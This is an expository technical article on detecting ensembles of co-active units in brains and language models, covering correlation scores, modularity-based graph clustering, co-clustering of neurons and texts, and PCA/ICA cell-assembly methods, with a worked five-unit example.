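# Finding groups of units in neural networks from the statistics of their joint activity

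## Units, activations and what counts as an ensemble

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, consists of many simple elements that pass signals to one another. An ensemble is a set of these elements that are repeatedly active together. Neuroscientists also use the older name, cell assembly. Three main families of methods find ensembles in recorded activity. The first draws a graph with links between elements that fire together and divides it into clusters, often by maximising modularity, a score that compares the links inside clusters with those expected by chance. The second comes from neuroscience and searches brain recordings for neurons that fire in synchrony more often than independent neurons would. The third, dictionary learning, looks for a set of activity patterns, a few of which add up to roughly the network's activity on any one occasion. Its main current form is the sparse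 autoencoder, a small network that learns such patterns from the activity of a larger one.

"Unit" is the general word for an element whose activity researchers record. A unit can be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or, in some studies, a pattern that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

### The activation matrix

All of these methods start from an activation matrix, which has one row per unit and one column per measurement. In a brain recording, the rows are neurons and the columns are periods of time. In *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011) divide a recording into short, non-overlapping time bins and count the spikes (the electrical pulses with which neurons signal) that each neuron fires in each bin. These counts are the entries of the matrix. They then rescale each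 row to mean zero and variance one so that neurons with high firing rates don't dominate the comparison.

Many recordings measure spikes indirectly. Calcium imaging films a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active. It can follow hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, but the signal is noisier and its timing coarser than with electrodes (Nelson and Bonner, 2021, *Neuronal Graphs*). Some methods therefore reduce the signal to a 1 or a 0 for each neuron in each frame.

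In a language model, the columns are tokens, the words and pieces of words into which the model's text is split. Each entry is a real number rather than a spike count, and it gives the output of one artificial neuron on one token. These neurons sit in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, usually one block per layer, and each applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) lists 12 layers of 3,072 neurons for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 80 layers of 28,672 for LLaMA-2-70B, so the matrix has about 37,000 rows for GPT-2 and 2.3 million for LLaMA-2-70B. Experimenters can add columns by feeding in more text, and they can read every unit exactly. Neuroscientists have neither advantage. Even the very large recording analysed in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding,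 Fahey and colleagues, 2025) covers an estimated 75,909 neurons in a single mouse.

Some numbers inside a language model don't make sensible rows, mainly the coordinates of the residual stream, the running internal state that carries information from layer to layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to this state, undo it in the weights that read the state, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates. A single coordinate therefore has no special status, whereas a single MLP neuron does because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

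Two units are co-active when both are active in the same column. A plain count of such columns favours units that are active often, so many methods use a correlation instead. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of columns in which each unit is active, and p₁₂ the share in which both are. The phi coefficient is then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Phi equals 0 for independent units and 1 for units that are active in exactly the same columns. It needs yes-or-no data, so using it on real-valued activations requires choosing a threshold. The ordinary Pearson correlation works on the raw numbers. Both measures are symmetric, so neither can show whether one unit drives the other.

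### Why researchers look for groups

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb asked why people can remain intelligent after losing large parts of the brain. One patient had an IQ of 160 or higher after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe, and a woman scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. If particular cells or pathways held particular concepts, such large losses should have done more damage. Hebb proposed that repeated stimulation slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse structure of cells that can act briefly as a closed system and then help to set off other assemblies. He suggested that thought consists of a series of these events, which he called a "phase sequence". On this theory, no single nerve cell is essential to any habit or perception.

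Hebb admitted that physiologists would find his theory "quite speculative". Its best-known part is the rule for how connections strengthen, although Brown (2020) argues in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that the assembly may matter more. Evidence for assemblies took decades to gather because it requires recording many neurons at once. Peter, Durstewitz and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Sparse convolutional coding for neuronal ensemble identification* that nobody had yet shown conclusively that assemblies exist and take part in information processing. Yuste and Cossart are more confident in *Neuronal ensembles*, citing newer techniques that use light to record and manipulate neurons. They define ensembles as groups of neurons with recurring patterns of coordinated activity, a level of organisation between the single neuron and the brain area.

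The motive is more practical for artificial networks, which would be much easier to interpret if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, but Elhage and colleagues found this rare in large language models. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, which is called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50, including a neuron highly active on lipstick and wild boars and another that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that responds both to code for selecting fields and to irregular strings of letters.

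The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network may need to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the pigeonhole principle then rules out a separate neuron for each property. Each property can still have its own direction, a particular mix of activity across many neurons. The directions interfere a little, which is tolerable as long as few properties are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each property was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to large networks.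 If it does, we should look for a single property in a combination of neurons, and Hebb's question applies to artificial networks too.

Some polysemanticity arises because neurons respond to word forms rather than meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" as a lender and as a riverside may simply be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested 407 ambiguous words in nine models and found that neuron activity consistently overlapped more between two sentences using the same word in different meanings than between two sentences using different words for the same meaning. Among the neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, counting only ambiguous words. When they corrected the score for this in GPT-2, using a method they describe as conservative, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. Word forms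 therefore probably do not fully explain polysemanticity, but they complicate the search for ensembles, because a set of neurons can fire together on "bank" without representing either meaning.

### Four meanings of "group"

The members of Hebb's assembly fired together, had strong connections with one another, and jointly acted on the next assembly. Later work has had to treat these properties separately, because units can have one without the others.

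Of the properties used to define an ensemble, an activation matrix directly shows only firing together. Some neuroscientists choose their terms to reflect this limit. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* avoids the term "cell assemblies" because it defines its groups only by synchronous firing within time bins, and does not link them to behaviour or to the neurons that might receive their signals.

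The evidence so far is mixed on whether units that fire together are also wired together. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of mouse neurons joined by a synapse with pairs whose branches came within 5 micrometres of each other but formed no synapse. The joined pairs responded more similarly to videos, within and across layers and areas of the visual cortex. Wagner-Carena, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Hebb's Vision*, also studied mouse visual cortex but began with assemblies, which they extracted from the joint activity of many neurons. They saw no marked increase in the strength of direct excitatory connections between members of an assembly. They did find stronger indirect inhibition of cells in other assemblies, which partly explains why an assembly stands out. The two studies need not conflict, because a pair of neurons can respond similarly without belonging to the same assembly.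 Wiring also leaves much of assembly membership unexplained in a simulated cortex, where every connection is known. In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, three features of the wiring removed at most 30%, 22% and 10% of the uncertainty about whether a neuron belonged to an assembly.

In a language model, two neurons in the same MLP block are not connected to each other, so if they fire together it is because they respond to similar inputs.

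Units can also form a group by having similar effects. For example, one neuron might make a closing bracket more likely in computer code and another might do so in ordinary prose, so their effects are alike even though they almost never fire together. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (Pompili, Todorova and colleagues, 2025) treats co-firing neurons as only "candidate" assemblies until a downstream "reader" neuron responds to them. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex and amygdala of rats revealed 347 pairs in which an amygdala neuron fired 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal assembly more reliably than expected by chance, and 502 pairs in the opposite direction. The reader responded more strongly to one spike from each of two members than to two spikes from the same member, provided the spikes came less than 25 milliseconds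 apart. This evidence comes from timing because, as Pompili and colleagues explain, present tools cannot silence a chosen assembly at the right instant. They instead tested whether learning changed the links between assemblies and readers, and found that it did.

Lastly, a set of units may be needed for the same task, which researchers can test by removing the units and seeing what fails. Ait Hou and Hwa identified GPT-2 neurons that distinguish the two senses of an ambiguous word and removed them by replacing their activity with its average. Removing neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. For the first sense, the changes were +0.55 and −0.10, but this result is weaker than it looks because removing the same number of random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64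 and −0.32. This procedure doesn't require the neurons to fire together, since a task can depend on one unit for an early step and on another for a later one.

### Choices that come before the data

A researcher also has to decide what form a group may take, which limits what any method can find. The simplest form is a partition, in which every unit belongs to exactly one group. Neurons in the brain do not seem to divide this way. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found that assemblies in the cortex and hippocampus of rats typically share neurons, and Wagner-Carena and colleagues found many overlapping assemblies along with some neurons that took part in none. A partition cannot represent overlap, and it can represent a unit that belongs to no group only by putting that unit in a group of its own.

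The choice of which rows to include also affects which groups a search can find. A search within one layer of a language model, or one brain area, misses groups that span several layers or areas. A search across layers finds them but does not distinguish units that respond to the same input in parallel from units that form successive steps of one process. Pompili and colleagues searched two brain areas separately, then looked for links between them.

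The width of the columns, or time bins, matters for a similar reason. Pompili and colleagues put the effective time scale of an assembly at up to about 20 to 25 milliseconds. With bins of that width, a prefrontal assembly and the amygdala neurons that respond to it will often fall into different bins. Bins of 100 milliseconds would usually put them together, and the method would probably report one large group. However, Peter and colleagues draw attention to patterns in which neurons fire one after another in a fixed order. With narrow bins, no two of these neurons need ever share a bin, so a method that looks only for synchrony will miss the pattern. For language models, the corresponding choice is whether units must be active on the same token or just somewhere in the same passage.

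Some methods need the number of groups in advance, while others, like that of Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues, estimate it by comparing the correlations in the data with those that independent neurons would produce. Comparing runs from different starting points can reveal that the number was set too high. Peter and colleagues set it to five for artificial data containing three patterns. Their method recovered the three real patterns from both of two random starting points, but it also found two spurious patterns in each run, and these differed between runs.

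### Five units, two ensembles

An example with five units and two ensembles, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, is small enough to compare methods by hand. In every column, each ensemble is active with probability 0.2, independently of the other. An active ensemble adds 1 to the activation of each of its members, so unit 3, which belongs to both, reaches 2 when both are active. Since each ensemble is either active or inactive, only four different columns can occur.

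| | Neither on | Only ensemble 1 | Only ensemble 2 | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of columns | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Units 1 and 2 have a Pearson correlation of 1, as do units 4 and 5, and units from different pairs have a correlation of 0. Unit 3 has a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each of the other four. If we record only whether each unit is active, unit 3 is active in 36% of columns and unit 1 in 20%. Unit 3 is active whenever unit 1 is, so φ = (0.20 − 0.20 × 0.36) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.67.

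No partition reproduces these ensembles. Assigning unit 3 to the first pair is exactly as good as assigning it to the second, and putting it in its own group loses both memberships. The data set is also unusually easy, with no noise, no idle units and members that never fail to fire.

The groups a method reports, in this example or in a real network, need to be tested in two ways. The first test is whether the groups recur when someone repeats the analysis on other data, from another random start, or on another network that learned the same task. Pompili and colleagues split their recordings into two sets of random time intervals and detected assemblies in each set independently; 99% matched across the two sets. The two extra patterns in the experiment by Peter and colleagues fail this test.

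The other test is whether the groups match what the network computes. A group can recur perfectly and still fail this test. In the five-unit example, unit 1 might be driving unit 2, or a hidden input might be driving both. The activation matrix would be the same in either case, and every repetition would return the same pair. Telling the two networks apart requires switching off unit 1 and checking whether unit 2 becomes inactive.

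## Clustering a graph of co-firing units

*Revealing cell assemblies at multiple levels of granularity* (Billeh, Schaub and colleagues, 2014) describes two steps shared by most methods for grouping neurons by their spikes. The researcher scores how similarly each pair of neurons fires, then divides the neurons into groups whose members have high scores with one another. The same steps work for artificial neurons. The scores form a graph in which each unit is a node and each score is the weight of the link between two nodes. Network scientists, who developed many of the algorithms for dividing such graphs, call the groups communities. They designed the algorithms mostly for other graphs, such as networks of friendships or links between web pages, and some of the algorithms' assumptions fit correlations badly.

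### Scoring pairs of units

The Pearson correlation and the phi coefficient compare how often two units fire together with how often they would if they were independent. Two other common scores, the Jaccard index and the summed product, make no such comparison. The Jaccard index divides the number of columns in which both units are active by the number in which at least one is. It ignores columns in which both are silent, which can be useful when units are rarely active. The summed product multiplies the two activations in each column and sums the results, so it needs no threshold for what counts as active. The table gives all four scores for three pairs in the five-unit example, with the summed product divided by the number of columns.

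| Score | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Mean product | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Units 1 and 4 are independent, yet the Jaccard index and the product both link them. The product also scores units 1 and 3 higher than units 1 and 2, even though units 1 and 2 always fire together, because unit 3 sometimes reaches an activation of 2. With the product, a very active unit can look closely connected to almost every other unit.

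All four scores are symmetric, but Billeh and colleagues designed one that is not. For every spike of neuron B, they add a contribution that shrinks exponentially with the time since neuron A last fired, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds for recorded data. They also correct for how often A fires. The score from A to B is high if B tends to fire just after A, and the score from B to A may be much lower. A high score doesn't show that A drives B, since a common input could reach A first.

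Every score is an estimate from a limited number of columns. The review *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) warns that these estimates are unreliable unless there are many more columns than units. N units have N(N − 1)/2 correlations, which is 4.7 million for one layer of GPT-2 and about 680 million for all its neurons.

### Thresholding the graph

Correlations in real data are almost never exactly zero, so the graph starts with a link between nearly every pair of units. Researchers usually choose a threshold and delete all weaker links. *Introduction to correlation networks* points out that the word "thresholding" is ambiguous, because some researchers keep the weights of the remaining links and others set them all to 1. Some also apply the threshold to the absolute value of the correlation. That would link two units that tend to be active at different times, which is the opposite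 of an ensemble.

Small differences in the score can decide which links are kept. In the five-unit example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps all of unit 3's links if the score is the Pearson correlation (0.71) and deletes them all if it is phi (0.67). MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, object more generally that thresholding removes a lot of noise but can also erase a group whose members correlate only weakly, even if they correlate much more with one another than with the rest. They prefer to keep every correlation and compare it with a null model's prediction.

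### Modularity

Modularity, the score Q, makes a comparison of this kind. Let L be the total weight of all links, and let the strength of a unit be the total weight of its own links. For each group s in a partition, l_s is the weight of the links inside the group and d_s is the sum of its members' strengths. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the score as

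Q = Σ_s [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ].

The first term is the share of all link weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share we would expect there if links were placed at random but every unit kept its strength. Under this null model, the expected weight between two units with strengths k_i and k_j is k_i k_j / 2L. Q is 0 if all units are in one group and is always below 1.

For the five-unit example, suppose we record only whether each unit fires and use phi as the weight. The pairs 1–2 and 4–5 have weight 1, the four pairs that contain unit 3 have weight 2/3, and the rest have weight 0. The total weight L is 14/3. Unit 3 has strength 8/3 and each of the others has 5/3.

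In the partition {1, 2, 3} | {4, 5}, the first group contains half of the total weight, against an expected share of (9/14)², or 0.413. The second contains 3/14 (0.214), against an expected (5/14)², or 0.128. Q is therefore (0.500 − 0.413) + (0.214 − 0.128) = 0.173. By symmetry, {1, 2} | {3, 4, 5} has the same Q. Putting unit 3 in its own group lowers Q to 0.092. Because the two best partitions tie, the shared unit, 3, ends up in one group or the other by chance.

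### Searching for the best partition

With five units we can check every partition, but the number of partitions grows so fast with the number of units that this soon becomes impossible. Maximising Q is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large graph. Researchers therefore use methods that find a good partition, but not necessarily the best one.

Spectral methods use linear algebra for the search. According to *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022), Newman rewrote Q in 2006 in terms of the eigenvectors of a "modularity matrix". Each entry of this matrix is the weight between two units minus the weight expected under the null model. An eigenvector assigns one number to each unit, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue tends to give the same sign to units that have more weight between them than expected. The simplest version puts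 units with positive numbers in one group and units with negative numbers in another, and can then divide each group again.

In the five-unit example, this eigenvector is (1, 1, 0, −1, −1). It separates the two pairs and gives unit 3 a value of 0, which shows that unit 3 sits between the groups. Assigning unit 3 to one group loses this information. Ordinary spectral clustering instead uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each unit's strength on the diagonal and the negated link weights elsewhere. It treats several eigenvectors as coordinates for the units and groups nearby points, usually with k-means, so it needs the number of groups in advance. For these five units, the same eigenvector separates the groups.

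The Louvain algorithm, one of the most popular, works by repeated small moves. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe its steps:

1. Put every unit in a group of its own.
2. Visit the units one at a time and move each to the group that raises Q the most, until no move helps.
3. Merge each group into a single node, add up the links between groups, and repeat step 2 on the smaller graph.
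4. Stop when Q no longer increases.

Suppose the algorithm visits the five units in order from 1 to 5. Unit 1 can raise Q by 0.151 by joining unit 2 or by 0.041 by joining unit 3, so it joins unit 2. Unit 3 would then gain 0.082 by joining the pair {1, 2}, but only 0.041 by joining unit 4 or unit 5, because these two are still alone. It therefore joins the pair, and unit 4 joins unit 5. In the reverse order, unit 3 ends up with units 4 and 5. Unit 3 fits both ensembles equally well, so the order of the visits determines which one it joins.

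Traag and colleagues found a more serious fault in Louvain. Suppose one node is the only bridge between two halves of a group. Louvain may move it to another group where it has stronger links. The two halves then have no link to each other, but they stay in the same group because moving any single node out would not improve the score. Once step 3 merges them into one node, the algorithm cannot separate them again. In Traag and colleagues' experiments, up to 25% of the groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Units that belong to two ensembles could easily act as such bridges. However, fully disconnected groups can appear only if some links are missing, so in graphs built from correlations this problem comes mainly from thresholding.

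Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement step before the merging. Within each group, it starts from single nodes and joins them only where they are well connected, choosing at random among the joins that raise Q but favouring larger gains. A group may split into several parts, each of which becomes a node in the smaller graph, so later moves can still separate them. Traag and colleagues proved that every group Leiden returns is connected. Leiden was also faster than Louvain and found slightly better partitions. On a network of 317,080 nodes from the bibliographic database DBLP, for example, its highest Q in ten replications was 0.839, against 0.826 for Louvain. Leiden doesn't help with unit 3, because the two partitions have the same score.

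Repeated runs can at least reveal such ties. Billeh and colleagues ran Louvain 100 to 500 times at each setting and measured how well the partitions agreed. In the five-unit example, repeated runs with random visiting orders would keep each pair together but place unit 3 sometimes with one pair and sometimes with the other, which suggests that it belongs to both.

### The resolution limit

Even a perfect search for the highest Q can merge groups that are clearly separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed this with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. Keeping the 30 groups separate gives Q = 0.876, but joining neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888.

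This happens because of the null model. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the expected weight, d₁d₂ / 2L. Each group here has 10 internal links and 2 external ones, so its members' strengths add up to 22, and the whole ring has 330 links. The expected number of links between two neighbours is therefore 22² / 660, or 0.73. They are joined by one link, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. With fewer than 22 groups in the ring, the expected number would be above 1 and the groups would stay separate. Whether Q separates two groups therefore depends on the size of the rest of the network, which may be unrelated to them.

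Fortunato and Barthélemy calculated that two groups joined by a single link may be merged if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole graph. If we keep the strongest 1% of links in one layer of GPT-2, about 47,000 remain, and the limit is about 150 internal links. Two fully linked ensembles of 17 neurons have 136 internal links each, so one link between them could be enough for them to be merged. Groups that share more links can be merged at much larger sizes.

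A common response is to multiply the expected term in Q by a resolution parameter, γ. Higher values give more and smaller groups. In the five-unit example, values below 0.62 put all five units together, and values from 0.62 to 1.4 give the tie between the two best partitions. From 1.4 to 3.36, unit 3 is alone, and above 3.36 every unit is alone. No value recovers both ensembles, since no partition can. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that even when the true groups do not overlap, often no value recovers them on realistic test graphs. Groups differ in size, so a value high enough to separate the small ones may break up the large ones.

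The Constant Potts Model, an alternative to modularity that Traag and colleagues also use, avoids the dependence on network size. It compares the links inside each group with γ times the number of pairs in the group, so γ acts as a minimum density. The researcher still has to choose γ. Billeh and colleagues instead scan many resolutions and look for partitions that persist over a wide range and are consistent across repeated runs.

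### Does the null model suit correlations?

Q's null model shuffles links while preserving each node's strength. This is reasonable for friendships, where popular people have more friends of every kind. Correlations cannot be shuffled so freely because they constrain one another. For example, if unit 1 is perfectly correlated with unit 2, and unit 2 with unit 3, then units 1 and 3 must be perfectly correlated too.

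MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out the expected value that Q subtracts from each link when the links are correlations. If we rescale all units to the same variance and include each unit's correlation with itself, the expected value for two units is the product of their correlations with the summed activity of all units. For independent units, it should be 0. The error is harmless if all groups are the same size, because then it adds the same constant to every pair. If the groups differ in size, the expected value is higher for pairs inside the larger groups, so their correlations add less to Q.

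MacMahon and Garlaschelli illustrated this with 1,000 time series in eight groups of 4 to 502 members. Series in the same group were perfectly correlated, and series in different groups were uncorrelated. The expected correlation inside the largest group was 0.75, only 0.25 below the actual correlation. They conclude that ordinary modularity "cannot properly detect communities" in such data. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because every pair inside a group still exceeds its expected value and every pair across groups falls below it, so the correct partition still has the highest Q. However, noise could easily overwhelm such a small margin.

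They propose three replacements for the null model. The first sets the expected correlation between any two different units to 0. The second also allows for the chance correlations that arise when the data has a limited number of columns, using a theory of the eigenvalues of random matrices. The third also removes the "global mode", a signal that raises or lowers all units together, like a general rise in a stock market. Without this step, a strong common signal would put every unit in the same group.

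The five-unit example shows that the choice isn't straightforward. If the null model expects 0, no pair in the example falls below expectation, so the best partition is one group of all five units. Removing the global mode does separate {1, 2} from {4, 5}, and unit 3 then contributes nothing wherever we put it. Yet this data set has no global signal, since the two ensembles are independent. The apparent global mode exists only because unit 3 links them. (The random-matrix theory assumes large matrices, so this is an illustration and not a fair test.)

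Results on real data also depend heavily on the null model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) likewise states that applying ordinary community detection to correlations gives biased results, and tests whether the highest Q is larger than in randomised matrices. With the null model that removes the global mode, the highest Q was not significant in any of five empirical data sets. With another null model, the test erred in the opposite direction and found significant communities in matrices that preserved only the strength of each node.

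Modularity has a related problem with neurons that belong to no ensemble. In *A functional clustering algorithm for the analysis of dynamic network data*, Feldt, Waddell and colleagues (2008) simulated 100 spike trains, 80 in four correlated groups of 20 and 20 from independent neurons. They joined similar trains step by step and stopped where Q was highest. By then, the procedure had joined independent neurons into false groups, probably because the null model expects almost no weight between two weakly correlated neurons, so joining them raises Q even if their correlation is small and due to chance. Feldt and colleagues also used absolute correlations, so every chance correlation, positive or negative, counted in favour of a link.

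Their own method instead decides when to stop by comparing the data with 5,000 to 10,000 copies in which each spike is shifted by a small random amount. The shifts preserve firing rates but destroy precise synchrony. The method joins the pair of trains whose similarity most exceeds that in the copies, treats the two as one train, and repeats until no pair is significantly similar. In the simulation, it found all four groups and left the 20 independent neurons ungrouped. This result is encouraging, but the simulated groups did not overlap and were all the same size.

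### Splitting a layer into experts

In *MoEfication*, an early application to language models, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) aimed to reduce the computation needed to run T5 models. In a version of T5-Large trained for a particular task, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons in the MLP blocks. They grouped neurons that fire together into what they called experts, so that the model could compute a few experts for each input and skip the others.

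"MoEfication" linked neurons in the same layer by the summed product of their activations, counting only inputs on which both were positive. It then used a graph-partitioning algorithm to find groups with strong internal links, keeping all groups the same size because equal groups are easier to compute in parallel. In T5-Large, this divided the 4,096 neurons in each MLP block into 128 groups, or "experts", of 32 neurons. Because the group size was an engineering choice, it is not evidence of the natural size of ensembles in the network.

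For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also split the layer in two other ways, one grouping neurons with similar input weights and the other ignoring both weights and co-firing. The table gives accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, when the model uses only 20% of its MLP neurons. The full model scores 81.3%. Each column uses a different way to choose experts: from the neurons' true activations, with a small network trained to predict those activations, or by comparing the input with the weights of one random neuron from each expert.

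| Basis for the groups | True activations | Trained network | One random neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 80.8% | 79.0% | 54.7% |
| Similar input weights | 80.9% | 78.7% | 41.8% |
| Neither | 80.0% | 75.0% | 29.2% |

Zhang and colleagues took the success of the conversion as evidence that these models contain functional groups. The first column is weak evidence for this, because arbitrary groups do almost as well when the choice of experts is ideal. With the trained network, co-activation does slightly better than input weights here, but the two tie on one other test and co-activation does slightly worse on another. The last column is stronger evidence. A single random neuron can stand in for its expert only if the expert's members respond to similar inputs, and by this measure the co-activation groups are clearly the most coherent.

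### Partitioning neurons and inputs together

A graph of co-firing neurons shows which neurons fire together but not on which inputs. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a model's neurons into K groups and its input texts into K groups. They pair each group of neurons with the texts on which those neurons should be most active, and call each pair a module. Their method also avoids scoring every pair of neurons, so they can search all layers at once.

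They studied three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The data were 8,400 texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation. For each neuron and text, they averaged the absolute activation over all tokens, then rescaled each neuron's values to make neurons comparable. Two neurons that are active in the same texts can therefore be grouped even if they never fire on the same token.

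Let U_k be the neurons in module k, S_k its texts, and A_ij the rescaled activation of neuron i on text j. The method maximises the product ξ · B, where

ξ = Σ_k Σ_(i∈U_k, j∈S_k) A_ij / Σ_k |U_k||S_k|

B = K / Σ_k [ 1 / (|U_k||S_k|) ].

The first quantity, ξ, is the average activation inside the modules. On its own it can favour one very large module and many tiny ones. B, the harmonic mean of the module sizes (counted as neurons times texts), prevents this because it drops sharply if any module becomes very small. Unlike Q, this objective has no null model. The preference for balanced modules is an assumption, so their similar sizes are partly a product of the method.

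The algorithm starts from a rough partition, for example from k-means. It keeps the groups of texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest ξ · B. It then keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until a full round changes nothing. Like Louvain, the algorithm can stop at a partition that is good but not the best.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with five others: k-means, a faster variant of k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering, and spectral co-clustering, which also groups rows and columns together. Their method always scored highest on ξ · B, as expected, because it is the only one that tries to maximise that product. In a fairer test, they used the average activation of each module to predict the category of 1,400 texts that the method had not seen. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 15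 modules, a simple classifier (logistic regression) was right 82.4% of the time using their modules and 79.1% using those from k-means, the best of the other methods. Their method did better for every model and number of modules they tried, though often by only a few percentage points.

The comparison doesn't include modularity-based methods or a random division of the neurons. Without a random division, it's hard to tell how much of the 82.4% depends on finding good modules, since even averages over arbitrary groups may differ between code and translation. The modules look meaningful. When K rises from 10 to 20 in the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming divides into more specific ones, including one for debugging. But another language model wrote the labels by summarising the texts on which each module was most active, so they describe only when the neurons fire.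 Yu and colleagues report no ablation to test what the neurons do, such as switching off the "mathematics" module and checking whether the model gets worse at mathematics.

The method also still limits each neuron to one module. The paper accepts this as a simplification and suggests examining activations afterwards to find a neuron's other modules. In the five-unit example, the objective would score the same two partitions equally, as Q does, because swapping the two ensembles leaves the data unchanged.

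### Predicting performance from the graph

A correlation graph may be informative even if it isn't divided into groups. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a separate graph for each of about 10,000 texts. The nodes were the coordinates of a model's hidden state in one layer, and the links were Pearson correlations across the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. They trained a small network to predict the model's perplexity on each text from that text's graph. For GPT-2, the predictions explained 91% of the variation in perplexity on new texts, compared with about 40% when the input was the activations instead of the graph.

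The graph has an advantage in this comparison because, with 768 coordinates, it supplies about 590,000 numbers, many more than the activations do. However, deleting 90% of the links made little difference, and with only the strongest 1% the predictions still explained over 60% of the variation. Much of the useful information therefore lies in a small number of strong links, which gives some support to the practice of thresholding graphs.

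Zheng and colleagues also tested whether well-connected coordinates affect the model's performance. In five Qwen2.5 models, they set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing random coordinates changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing those with the strongest links lowered it by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest, more than removing the most active ones did. Although no single coordinate is special in principle, the ablation suggests that trained models rely on some far more than others. It does not show that the coordinates form groups, because Zheng and colleagues chose them for their individual connections and left open whether the graphs are modular.

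## Cell-assembly detection from neuroscience

Unit 3 belongs to two ensembles, but a partition can put it in only one. The standard method for recordings of neurons starts from the same correlations but describes each ensemble by a list of weights, one per neuron, so a neuron can have a large weight in several ensembles.

The method combines two older statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Peyrache, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Principal component analysis of ensemble recordings reveals cell assemblies*, showed how to test the patterns from PCA for significance and how to follow them through time. Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort (2013), in *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations*, compared three methods based on PCA and ICA on simulated spikes and combined several of their features. The combination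 is still in use. For example, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, applied it to rats that had to learn new food locations every day. The steps are:

1. Divide the recording into time bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin.
2. Z-score each neuron, which means subtracting its average count and dividing by its standard deviation.
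3. Compute the correlation between every pair of neurons.
4. Find the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and keep those too large to be due to chance.
5. Rotate the corresponding components with ICA, so that each one describes a single ensemble.
6. Take the neurons with large weights as the members.
7. Calculate how strongly each ensemble is active in each bin.

### Binning and rescaling the spikes

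Most researchers choose bins of 10 to 30 milliseconds. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2011) cite estimates that a neuron in the waking cortex adds up its inputs over roughly that time, so spikes in the same bin can act together on a neuron that receives them. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* uses 10 milliseconds because a signal takes about that long to cross a column of the rat's auditory cortex. In these recordings, wider bins gave fewer and larger ensembles, and the ensembles carried the most information about the sounds with bins of 10 to 15 milliseconds. Peyrache and colleagues used 100-millisecond bins.

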